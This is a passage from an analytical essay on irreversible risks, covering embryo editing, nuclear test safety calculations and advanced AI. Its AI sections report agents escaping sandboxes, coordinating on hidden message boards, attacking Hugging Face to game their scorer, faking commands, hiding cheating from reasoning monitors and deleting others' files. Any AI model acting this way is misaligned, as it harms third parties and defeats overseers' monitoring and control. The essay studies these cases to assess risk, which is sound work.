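The editing would have to be much more reliable too. If each edit reached both copies in 61 per cent of cells, as in the Columbia experiment with *PCSK9*, fewer than 1 per cent of cells would have all ten edits. Even if each edit succeeded in 99 per cent of cells, about a tenth of the cells would lack at least one.

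Xalq Qazeti's *Polygenic genome editing in human embryos* lists caveats to the estimates, several of which come from Visscher and colleagues. Scientists know too few causal variants, a variant that raises the risk of one disease may protect against another, and a new drug could make the edit unnecessary. A response in *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), accepts that the reductions are possible in theory but argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. That is the better reading for now. The model is useful for showing what accurate editing of known causes might achieve, but nobody can yet edit that accurately or knows enough of the causes.

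The same method could be used for enhancement. One of Berry's slides in Berkeley read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement", because so few couples need editing to avoid disease. Tie rules out using it to raise intelligence. Intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing, so most experts doubt that editing could raise it much soon. The risk of unknown side effects also grows with the number of edits, and a child could not later reverse the ones that turned out badly.

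### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from a preference for whatever people are used to. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this. They ask anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who says yes to both must believe that present intelligence is close to the best possible level, and should explain why, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped there.

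They add a second version, told as a story. A poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, so people take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the beginning. Hardly anyone would want to damage their brains to prevent this. If the higher level is good when it arrives this way, it is hard to see why it would be bad when it results from deliberate enhancement.

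One reply is that irreversibility is a reason for caution about edits in either direction. An irreversible edit that lowered intelligence would be a mistake, and one meant to raise it might turn out to be a mistake too. A parent who waits can still choose a better edit for a later child. This reply, which repeats the argument for quasi-option value, passes the test because it gives a reason to keep the present level of intelligence without assuming that level is ideal.

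However, the reply supports waiting, not a permanent refusal. It gets weaker as scientists learn more, and it doesn't apply to enhancements that people can stop using. Bostrom and Ord also assume that their therapy is safe and that the people who receive it have chosen it. Someone can agree that more intelligence would be good and still object to editing embryos to get it, because a failed edit would stay with a person who had no say. Their test is a good answer to people who think the present human level of intelligence is sacred, but it does little to show that any actual edit is worth the risk.

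### Enhancing intelligence before building superintelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the group that organised the Berkeley meeting, wants enhancement because of AI, which he told Undark is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes that a more intelligent next generation would have a better chance of guiding humanity through the danger.

The obvious objection is that enhanced children would take decades to start contributing to science. If researchers needed until 2037 to make editing safe, and the first enhanced children began scientific work at 25, those children would contribute nothing before about 2062. If polygenic editing takes the full three decades that Visscher and colleagues allow, the date is closer to 2080. Choosing among unedited embryos could start sooner, but its effect on intelligence is likely to be small, and the children would still have to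 grow up.

The plan therefore makes sense only if superintelligence arrives very late or governments hold it back for decades. Under the simplified launch rule, the best delay was 39 years when the background risk to humanity was low. A delay that long might leave time for one enhanced generation, but it would harm people alive today in the way Bostrom objects to.

More intelligent people might not use their ability as Benson-Tilsen hopes. Some could work on making AI more powerful, and their parents couldn't stop them. Supporters can still treat enhancement as insurance in case AI progress stalls or a ban lasts. That is a reason to continue laboratory research, but not to start pregnancies before the method is safe, because saving a few years would make little difference to a plan that takes several decades.

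## Which steps in developing advanced AI cannot be taken back?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A company that holds the only copies can delete them far more easily than a doctor can remove an edit from a child's cells. Once outsiders have the weights, the company can no longer get rid of the model. Even without a leak, a society could lose the power to switch AI off by coming to depend on it for decisions that people can no longer make themselves.

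### From discovery to internal use

A company cannot take back a method for building advanced AI, such as a new way of training, once it has published it. It can decline to use a method it discovers and keep it secret, but rivals may rediscover it. Governments could still make a known method hard to use. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI. He argues that governments could enforce these limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. A fixed limit would get weaker over time, though, as researchers learned to do more with less computing power.

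Training a model is easier to reverse. The developer loses what it spent, but it can delete the weights or lock them away. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company quarantined the weights of a research model in July 2026 after copies of it had broken into another company's systems. But locking up a model does not undo what it did during training. In May, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) found an unauthorised way onto the internet during OpenAI's training runs.

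After a developer has used a model for its own work, staff who switch the model off must also find and check whatever it changed. This is simple if the model drafted reports, but if it wrote security software or helped to train its successor, they may have to redo that work. Only the developer is well placed to do this. A government could order the developer to do so, but officials may not know that the model exists.

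### Recalling a hosted model

Most people use advanced AI through a hosted service, where the model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore withdraw the model from everyone at once, as happened in June 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for all its customers.

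Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards against misuse). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. It then relaxed the controls, and both models were back by 1 July.

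Whoever was right about the danger, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people, and restored it 19 days later. A developer can withdraw such a product whenever it likes, and a government can force it to if the developer is subject to its laws. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had used that power before, but never so broadly. In effect, the order made their permission a condition of offering the two models.

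The episode was a fairly easy test because customers could still use Anthropic's other models and the company obeyed, although Bove cites a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A recall also only stops further use. If an attacker had used Fable to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, they would still have known about it after 12 June.

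### Open weights

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The publisher can take down its own copy and governments can punish people who share others, but they would have to find every copy to undo the release. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the publisher discovers a dangerous flaw, it can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

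Stolen weights are nearly as hard to recover. A thief may guard them closely, so there may be fewer copies to destroy, but the developer is unlikely to know where they are. If the thief is a foreign state, getting them back might take an act of war.

Permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. Foreign customers lost Fable overnight because of a decision by a government that most of them could not vote for. No government could cut off people running an open model on their own machines in that way. Many open models are too weak to do serious damage, so publishing them is irreversible but harmless. But a publisher has to judge a model's danger for the whole of its future, including whatever tools and extra training other people add later. OpenAI expects open models to match the skills of its July intruders soon. A company that publishes such a model by mistake cannot do what Anthropic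 did on 12 June.

### Dependence and control

Economic dependence makes AI hard to give up. An insurance company that had replaced its claims assessors with AI would have to hire and train new ones, and if the whole industry had stopped taking trainees ten years earlier, few people would be left to teach them. A company that gave up AI alone would also lose customers to rivals that kept using it. Reversal would therefore take a law that applied to all insurers, followed by years of rebuilding the workforce.

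In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that competition will push managers and military commanders to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. He expects the systems to keep giving good advice until the human role is little more than clicking "yes, go ahead". By then, he thinks, people will be unable to turn the systems off, just as they cannot turn off the oil industry or the internet today.

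The comparison is reasonable for AI as a whole but less so for any particular model. An economy that cannot manage without AI can still drop one faulty model if a dozen others do the same work. Switching would not help if all the models had the same fault, which is quite possible because developers use similar methods. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real-world systems during testing.

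Giving AI control over decisions can also be hard to reverse. A board that follows an AI system's advice can stop doing so, provided its members still understand the business well enough to decide for themselves. Reversal is much harder if AI systems also run what people would need to take back control, such as communications, weapons and the police. A president might still have the legal right to overrule those systems, but that right would be useful only while they obeyed. Aguirre calls a move to such "sovereign" AI irreversible and says that humanity as a whole should decide deliberately whether to make it. The practical danger, as with a growing solar geoengineering programme, is that the move happens without anyone making a decision that feels final.

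### The argument that there is no second attempt

Some researchers believe that building superintelligence is itself irreversible, whatever people then choose to do with it. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the central passage of that 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They divide the development of AI into a time before it could kill everyone and a time after. Their argument has four premises:

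1. Engineers can safely test an AI system only while it is too weak to kill everyone or to stop them changing its goals.
2. At some point AI becomes strong enough to do both.
3. Methods that worked on the weak system may fail on the strong one, because its abilities and its circumstances are different.
4. A misaligned system that is strong enough will resist correction, and it will win.

If all four are true, engineers cannot correct a mistake that shows up only in the strong system, so the methods have to work "on the first try".

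We have reason to expect resistance because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and keeps that goal. Baum's chess-playing AGI would find fewer good moves if its makers turned it off or gave it something else to do, so it would have a reason to stop them.

In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that human science could overcome all the difficulties of alignment he lists if researchers had a hundred years and could keep trying. He notes that researchers spent decades building neural networks with a complicated mathematical function that worked badly, until someone found that a very simple one worked much better. He expects alignment to have simple, robust solutions too, but fears that people will build superintelligence before finding them.

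The premise that AI will become strong enough to take over covers different cases, depending on which systems hold the power. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several. One AI system might be able to take over alone. A group might be able to if its members coordinated. Or many systems might each take a little power for themselves, quickly or over a long period, and together leave people with none. Carlsmith thinks developers should try to make sure that no single system can ever take over alone. It is harder to see how they could avoid the other cases while using superhuman AI throughout the economy.

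AI might also gain strength gradually, in which case a system could make a weak attempt and fail, and people would learn from it. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that an AI with a 10 per cent chance of success might try anyway, for fear that a later AI would succeed first. The essay replies that a system with a 95 per cent chance is still in a situation nobody has tested. This is right, but the failed attempt would probably change how people behaved before they built the stronger system.

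Most critics focus on whether early tests are informative. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects ordinary trial and error to provide a lot of useful feedback. Sam Marks adds there that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in similar enough but less dangerous conditions.

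Unlike a rocket, an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure measures how often the model thought about being tested, not whether it behaved better as a result.

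There is some evidence that tests remain useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how a test works. Those models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. However, this evidence comes from systems that could not take over even if they passed the tests. A system that expected to be able to take over after release would have a much stronger reason to behave well until then, and experiments on weaker systems cannot settle whether it would do so.

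As for resistance, engineers might not need perfect alignment if they could catch a misaligned system and fix it in time. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this for early AGI. The plan depends on people being able to see what a system is doing, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

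In one of AISI's simulations, researchers asked models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. A monitoring program tracked the models' actions but had no access to their reasoning. Where the sandbox was weakest, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, even though AISI had a version without the usual safeguards. Because the researchers told the models to escape, the results are evidence of what Mythos 5.2 can do on request but only weak evidence of what it would choose to do.

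Yudkowsky and Soares argue convincingly that an error after the takeover point would be final, but their claim that the error is nearly certain needs much more support. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that their book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The phrase "first try" understates the difficulty in one respect, though, because every later system with the same power must also be safe. If each new generation had a 2 per cent chance of trying to take over, the chance that at least one of ten generations would try would be about 18 per cent. Safe early systems might lower that figure by helping people align or contain later ones.

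### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow process in which people adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. On this view, even very rapid progress in laboratories changes the world only as fast as human institutions can adapt.

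Slow adoption gives people time to notice errors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone lets it make highly consequential ones. A system that turned every instruction into a disaster, like Baum's genie, would fail these early trials and lose its customers. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system much power over the world, and expect people to keep control with ordinary engineering methods such as audits, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs.

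They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures and recover from them. For example, email filters can stop fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. They oppose policies that confine advanced AI to a few developers, partly because a failure at one of those developers would then affect everybody.

This is a good account of economic dependence, where the pace depends on managers, customers and regulators, but it is less convincing about deception. A system that behaves well in small matters because it is waiting for larger ones would also have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem to detect during development, so their answer depends on the same monitoring that AISI finds is getting harder.

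Slow adoption also gives no protection against something that goes wrong inside the laboratory, before there is anything to adopt.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, including a research model it never intended to sell, could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

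The agents were trying to get better scores. Many had impossible tasks, and they hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May an internal team observed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios reports that the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the security team rebuilt the affected software after an outage. This wiped the message board, but the leaders of that work did not know how significant it was, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Hugging Face cut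 off the intruders on 13 July. OpenAI got its own decisive alert on 19 July, more than two months after the first message, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The error was therefore visible in time to prevent the attack, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what they were seeing. Better monitoring would have helped, as would a rule that such an alert stops the test until someone can explain it.

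Once people understood what was happening, ordinary measures worked. The two companies shut the agents out, replaced stolen credentials and repaired the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this as an example of resilience. But a model with no customers caused the incident, and it had reached another company's servers within days.

None of this shows that the agents wanted lasting power or could have kept it. METR did not examine whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. But about 7 per cent of the agent records it studied contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one instruction while running another. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but it would also deceive a person reading the records. The examples METR found were small and obvious, and it could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones.

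Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a more pessimistic view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. They might then tamper with the company's security and recruit newer models, and future groups of agents might hide so well that nobody gets such a clear warning again.

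Her percentage is a personal impression, and no agreed scale exists for measuring it. The remaining steps also include the hardest ones, such as staying hidden from people who are looking and eventually overcoming governments. Her point about warnings is stronger. The agents in July made little effort to hide from humans, so their being caught is weak evidence that people would catch agents that tried to hide.

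### How AI could make values or rulers permanent

Control could be lost permanently even without a misaligned system, because people could use obedient AI to lock in their own values or rule. Past regimes that claimed to be eternal ended because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, officials stopped obeying, or rivals conquered them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove each of these causes.

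A regime could store a detailed digital record of its goals, along with AI systems able to interpret those goals as its founders intended. These systems would not age, and officials could periodically compare each one with a stored original and reset it if it had drifted. Copies kept in many places would protect against a local disaster. With AI police and soldiers, the regime would not need human ones to cooperate.

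A regime could plausibly preserve its founding instructions for very long periods by keeping several copies. If a single copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, it will last about a century on average. If the regime keeps 11 such copies, and officials restore them all every year to match the majority, the instructions are lost only when at least six copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is less than one in two billion a year, so the instructions would probably last for more than a billion years.

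Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They do not claim that anyone is likely to do this.

The condition about most of the world's power is hard to meet. No state or company is close to holding that much power today, and a regime with serious rivals would have to keep changing to compete with them. One group might meet the condition by using AI to seize power, or the major powers might agree to such a regime to end a dangerous race.

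A second weakness is that copying protects only against errors that affect the copies independently. If the founders made a mistake in the original, every copy repeats it. Identical AI systems that face a new situation might also all reinterpret the founders' wishes in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Resetting them to the stored original would restore the old interpretation, but they would presumably reach the new one again when the situation recurred. A regime could therefore last a very long time without staying faithful to what its founders wanted.

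The scheme also depends on solving alignment well enough for AI systems to obey their founders over long periods. Progress on alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives would-be permanent rulers a tool they now lack.

The philosopher William MacAskill has extended the argument to cases without a world dictatorship. He warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI could entrench the values of whoever controlled it. His later essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes several ways the effects of present choices might last, in reply to people who think that, extinction aside, those effects fade with time. People who no longer died of old age could keep their positions indefinitely. A generation could design the preferences of its successors, whether human or digital. If settled star systems were easy to defend, the first to arrive might keep them for good, so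 early rules about who may claim what in space could matter for as long as anyone lives there.

These possibilities are much more speculative than a military takeover, and some depend on technologies that nobody has built. Predicting that a choice will last for millions of years is also hard when no human institution has lasted more than a few thousand. MacAskill would reply that those institutions all relied on people who died. That is true, and it is a reason to think the historical record may be a poor guide, but it is not evidence that the new arrangements would work.

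A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove for even a single century would do irreparable harm to everyone who lived and died under it, so the case for caution does not depend on such a government lasting millions of years. Its subjects would most need a way to change the arrangement later, which is why most constitutions contain an amendment procedure. The founders of an AI-enforced order could include one too, but they would have to do so while they still had some reason to fear being on the losing side.

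## Do more competent developers make catastrophe less likely?

More competent developers probably make fewer fatal mistakes with any given technology, but competence consists of several abilities, and developers often have some without the others. Technical skill is the ability to make a technology work. Organisational reliability is the ability to foresee, notice and correct failures consistently across a large staff. Judgement is the ability to decide well whether to proceed at all. He Jiankui had enough skill to edit embryos but very poor judgement about whether to start a pregnancy with them.

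OpenAI showed a similar split in July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the company had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns, which was sound judgement. The model had made headlines in May for its mathematics, so its developers were clearly skilled. But despite an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, it had also hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. A day after disclosing this, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in.

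Anthropic then checked its own records. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a "miscommunication" had left Anthropic's models with access to the open internet during security tests, and that in three cases a model had broken into a real company's systems. Both developers have talented engineers, but more technical skill would not have prevented this mistake, because people in any organization can misunderstand who was supposed to disconnect something.

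### Two calculations about the bomb

The fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether a bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen, and in July 1945 the first bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico. The best-known written version of the argument, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, after the test.

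A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. At the temperatures required, it loses energy mainly through radiation that electrons emit as they pass nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. Even at that rate, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, reached its minimum of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. The inside of an atomic bomb reaches at most a thousandth of that temperature. Heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a region that large another form of cooling would increase the safety factor.

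The report still allowed that some more complicated kind of burning might keep itself going, and it called for further work because its argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiments. Five atomic bombs had already exploded by then. Later physicists with better data confirmed the report's conclusion.

Physicists were better placed than anyone to estimate the risk, but their skill did not qualify them to decide how small a risk was acceptable. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability. With some 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million risk would mean about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

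Nine years after Trinity, American weapon designers badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested on Bikini Atoll. They expected 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Nielsen explains in *Which Future?* (2026) that the fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fuel for fusion, much faster than they expected. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused deaths, though the number of deaths is disputed.

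Poor physics was only part of the failure. Forecasters had warned shortly before the test that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. They then took about two days to evacuate the atoll of Rongelap.

The physicists who studied the atmosphere did not know the fusion rate, so they assumed an extremely high one and checked whether the result was still safe. Castle Bravo's designers instead relied on their best estimate of the yield, 6 megatons. Lithium-6 made up roughly 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb. If the designers had assumed that all the lithium would behave like lithium-6, simple scaling would have given 6/0.4 = 15 megatons, which was the actual yield. The match is partly luck, because most of the energy came from uranium, but even a crude upper limit would have shown that they needed to clear a much larger area.

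The atmosphere calculation was open to the same kind of error, though. Assuming a high fusion rate allowed for ignorance about a process the physicists had thought of, but not for a process they had overlooked. An overlooked process caused the error at Bikini, and the 1946 report acknowledged that it could not exclude one. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord recounts both cases and says that getting one of the two calculations right does not mean the risk at Trinity was 50 per cent. He still considers the record too poor to justify staking humanity's future on such a calculation.

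Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had given a general form of this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *q* is the chance that an argument for safety is flawed, the chance of disaster is

(1 − *q*) × (risk if the argument is sound) + *q* × (risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and when it does, the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Better developers can lower *q*, but once the calculated risk is tiny, almost all the remaining danger comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

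Physicists could put an upper limit on how fast nitrogen burns because they understood how hot gases lose energy. Nobody has a theory of how training shapes an AI system's aims that would give a similar limit on how badly a superintelligence might behave, so AI developers have no such calculation to check.

### Are accidents normal?

Castle Bravo's excess yield came from one large error, but many industrial accidents come from several small ones that combine. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have such accidents however good their staff are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

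Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators reduced the flow that was keeping the reactor from melting. Each of these faults was minor by itself.

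Perrow argued that more safety equipment may not help, because every addition makes the system more complex. Better management can't fully solve the problem either, because a complex system needs staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs them to follow central orders exactly, and an organisation can't fully do both. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

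Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, trained constantly, and kept people and equipment in reserve. They also passed authority down the ranks in an emergency, so even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor was formally commended.

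The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the Berkeley group's theory to fit the evidence well, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred, but he found that it fit less well than Perrow's.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

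Sagan also found a case in which a safety measure became a hazard. The Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the radar, it could ask the crew whether the cause was an attack or a fault. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar and one of the bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

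Sagan thought the organisations often failed to learn from such events, because officers who feared blame kept them quiet or described them as proof that the safeguards had worked. His test is not conclusive, because there was no accidental war and nobody can say how close any of these incidents came to causing one. But he examined what happened inside the organisations, where the two theories make different predictions, and Perrow's predictions were more accurate.

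AI developers only partly meet Perrow's conditions. They can usually pause a training run, which makes it less tightly coupled than a reactor, but this doesn't hold when a thousand agents are working faster than anyone can read. In July 2026, OpenAI unwittingly deleted its agents' message board, which was the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described. The Berkeley group's remedies are still worth copying, but a carrier crew repeats the same operation thousands of times with aircraft it understands, while an AI company changes its most important systems every few months.

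### A penalty in the wrong place

Google reported a small training error of its own in October 2026. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

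Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61 per cent during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of cheating solutions also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same, so the penalty probably taught the model not to mention it.

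A manager who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. But the run was small and contributed to no released model. Its results show what this kind of penalty can do, but not how often Google makes such mistakes.

Google's general policy is to avoid training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning. Having the right policy did not prevent the accident, but the company measured the damage and published its findings. The carrier's officers rewarded the sailor for the same behaviour. Publishing the findings also makes Google look worse than a competitor that made the same mistake but never checked for it.

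Published safety reports also have limits. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of one such report, the blogger thezvi complains that the report switched between two older models as the comparison so that the new model always came out ahead. Developers increasingly rely on an overall assessment of risk instead of fixed thresholds, and thezvi thinks this works only if the company has a strong safety culture. Outsiders would therefore have to judge the culture before they could trust the assessment.

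### What a model's behaviour reveals about its developer

Independent tests avoid this problem because the developer does not choose what to report. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often different AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

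Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give these rates, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

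Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, an agent that met 100 such opportunities to cheat in a day would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. Gray Swan argues, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that models often learn this habit in training and that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher.

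The table is weak evidence for ranking companies. The scores of Google's two models differ almost eightfold. OpenAI has the best score, but its agents broke into Hugging Face five months earlier. It may have learned from that episode, or it may have trained away the particular behaviour that everyone was now measuring. The table cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not measure whether OpenAI would contain its next experiment properly.

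Results also vary between tests. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative research on a different benchmark, in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. In one scenario, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. A low score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

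A high cheating rate is still evidence of how carefully a developer checks its training tasks, which is one part of its reliability. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat readily, but mostly when it believed it was being graded. In ordinary conversation it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. So if a model cheats in half of its test runs, its developer has probably been careless about training tasks, but the model isn't necessarily malicious in general.

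Judgement is the hardest of the three abilities to test, and cheating rates are weak evidence about it. A reckless decision to proceed can turn out well by luck, and a developer that wisely holds back may never find out what it avoided.

### Competence at philosophy

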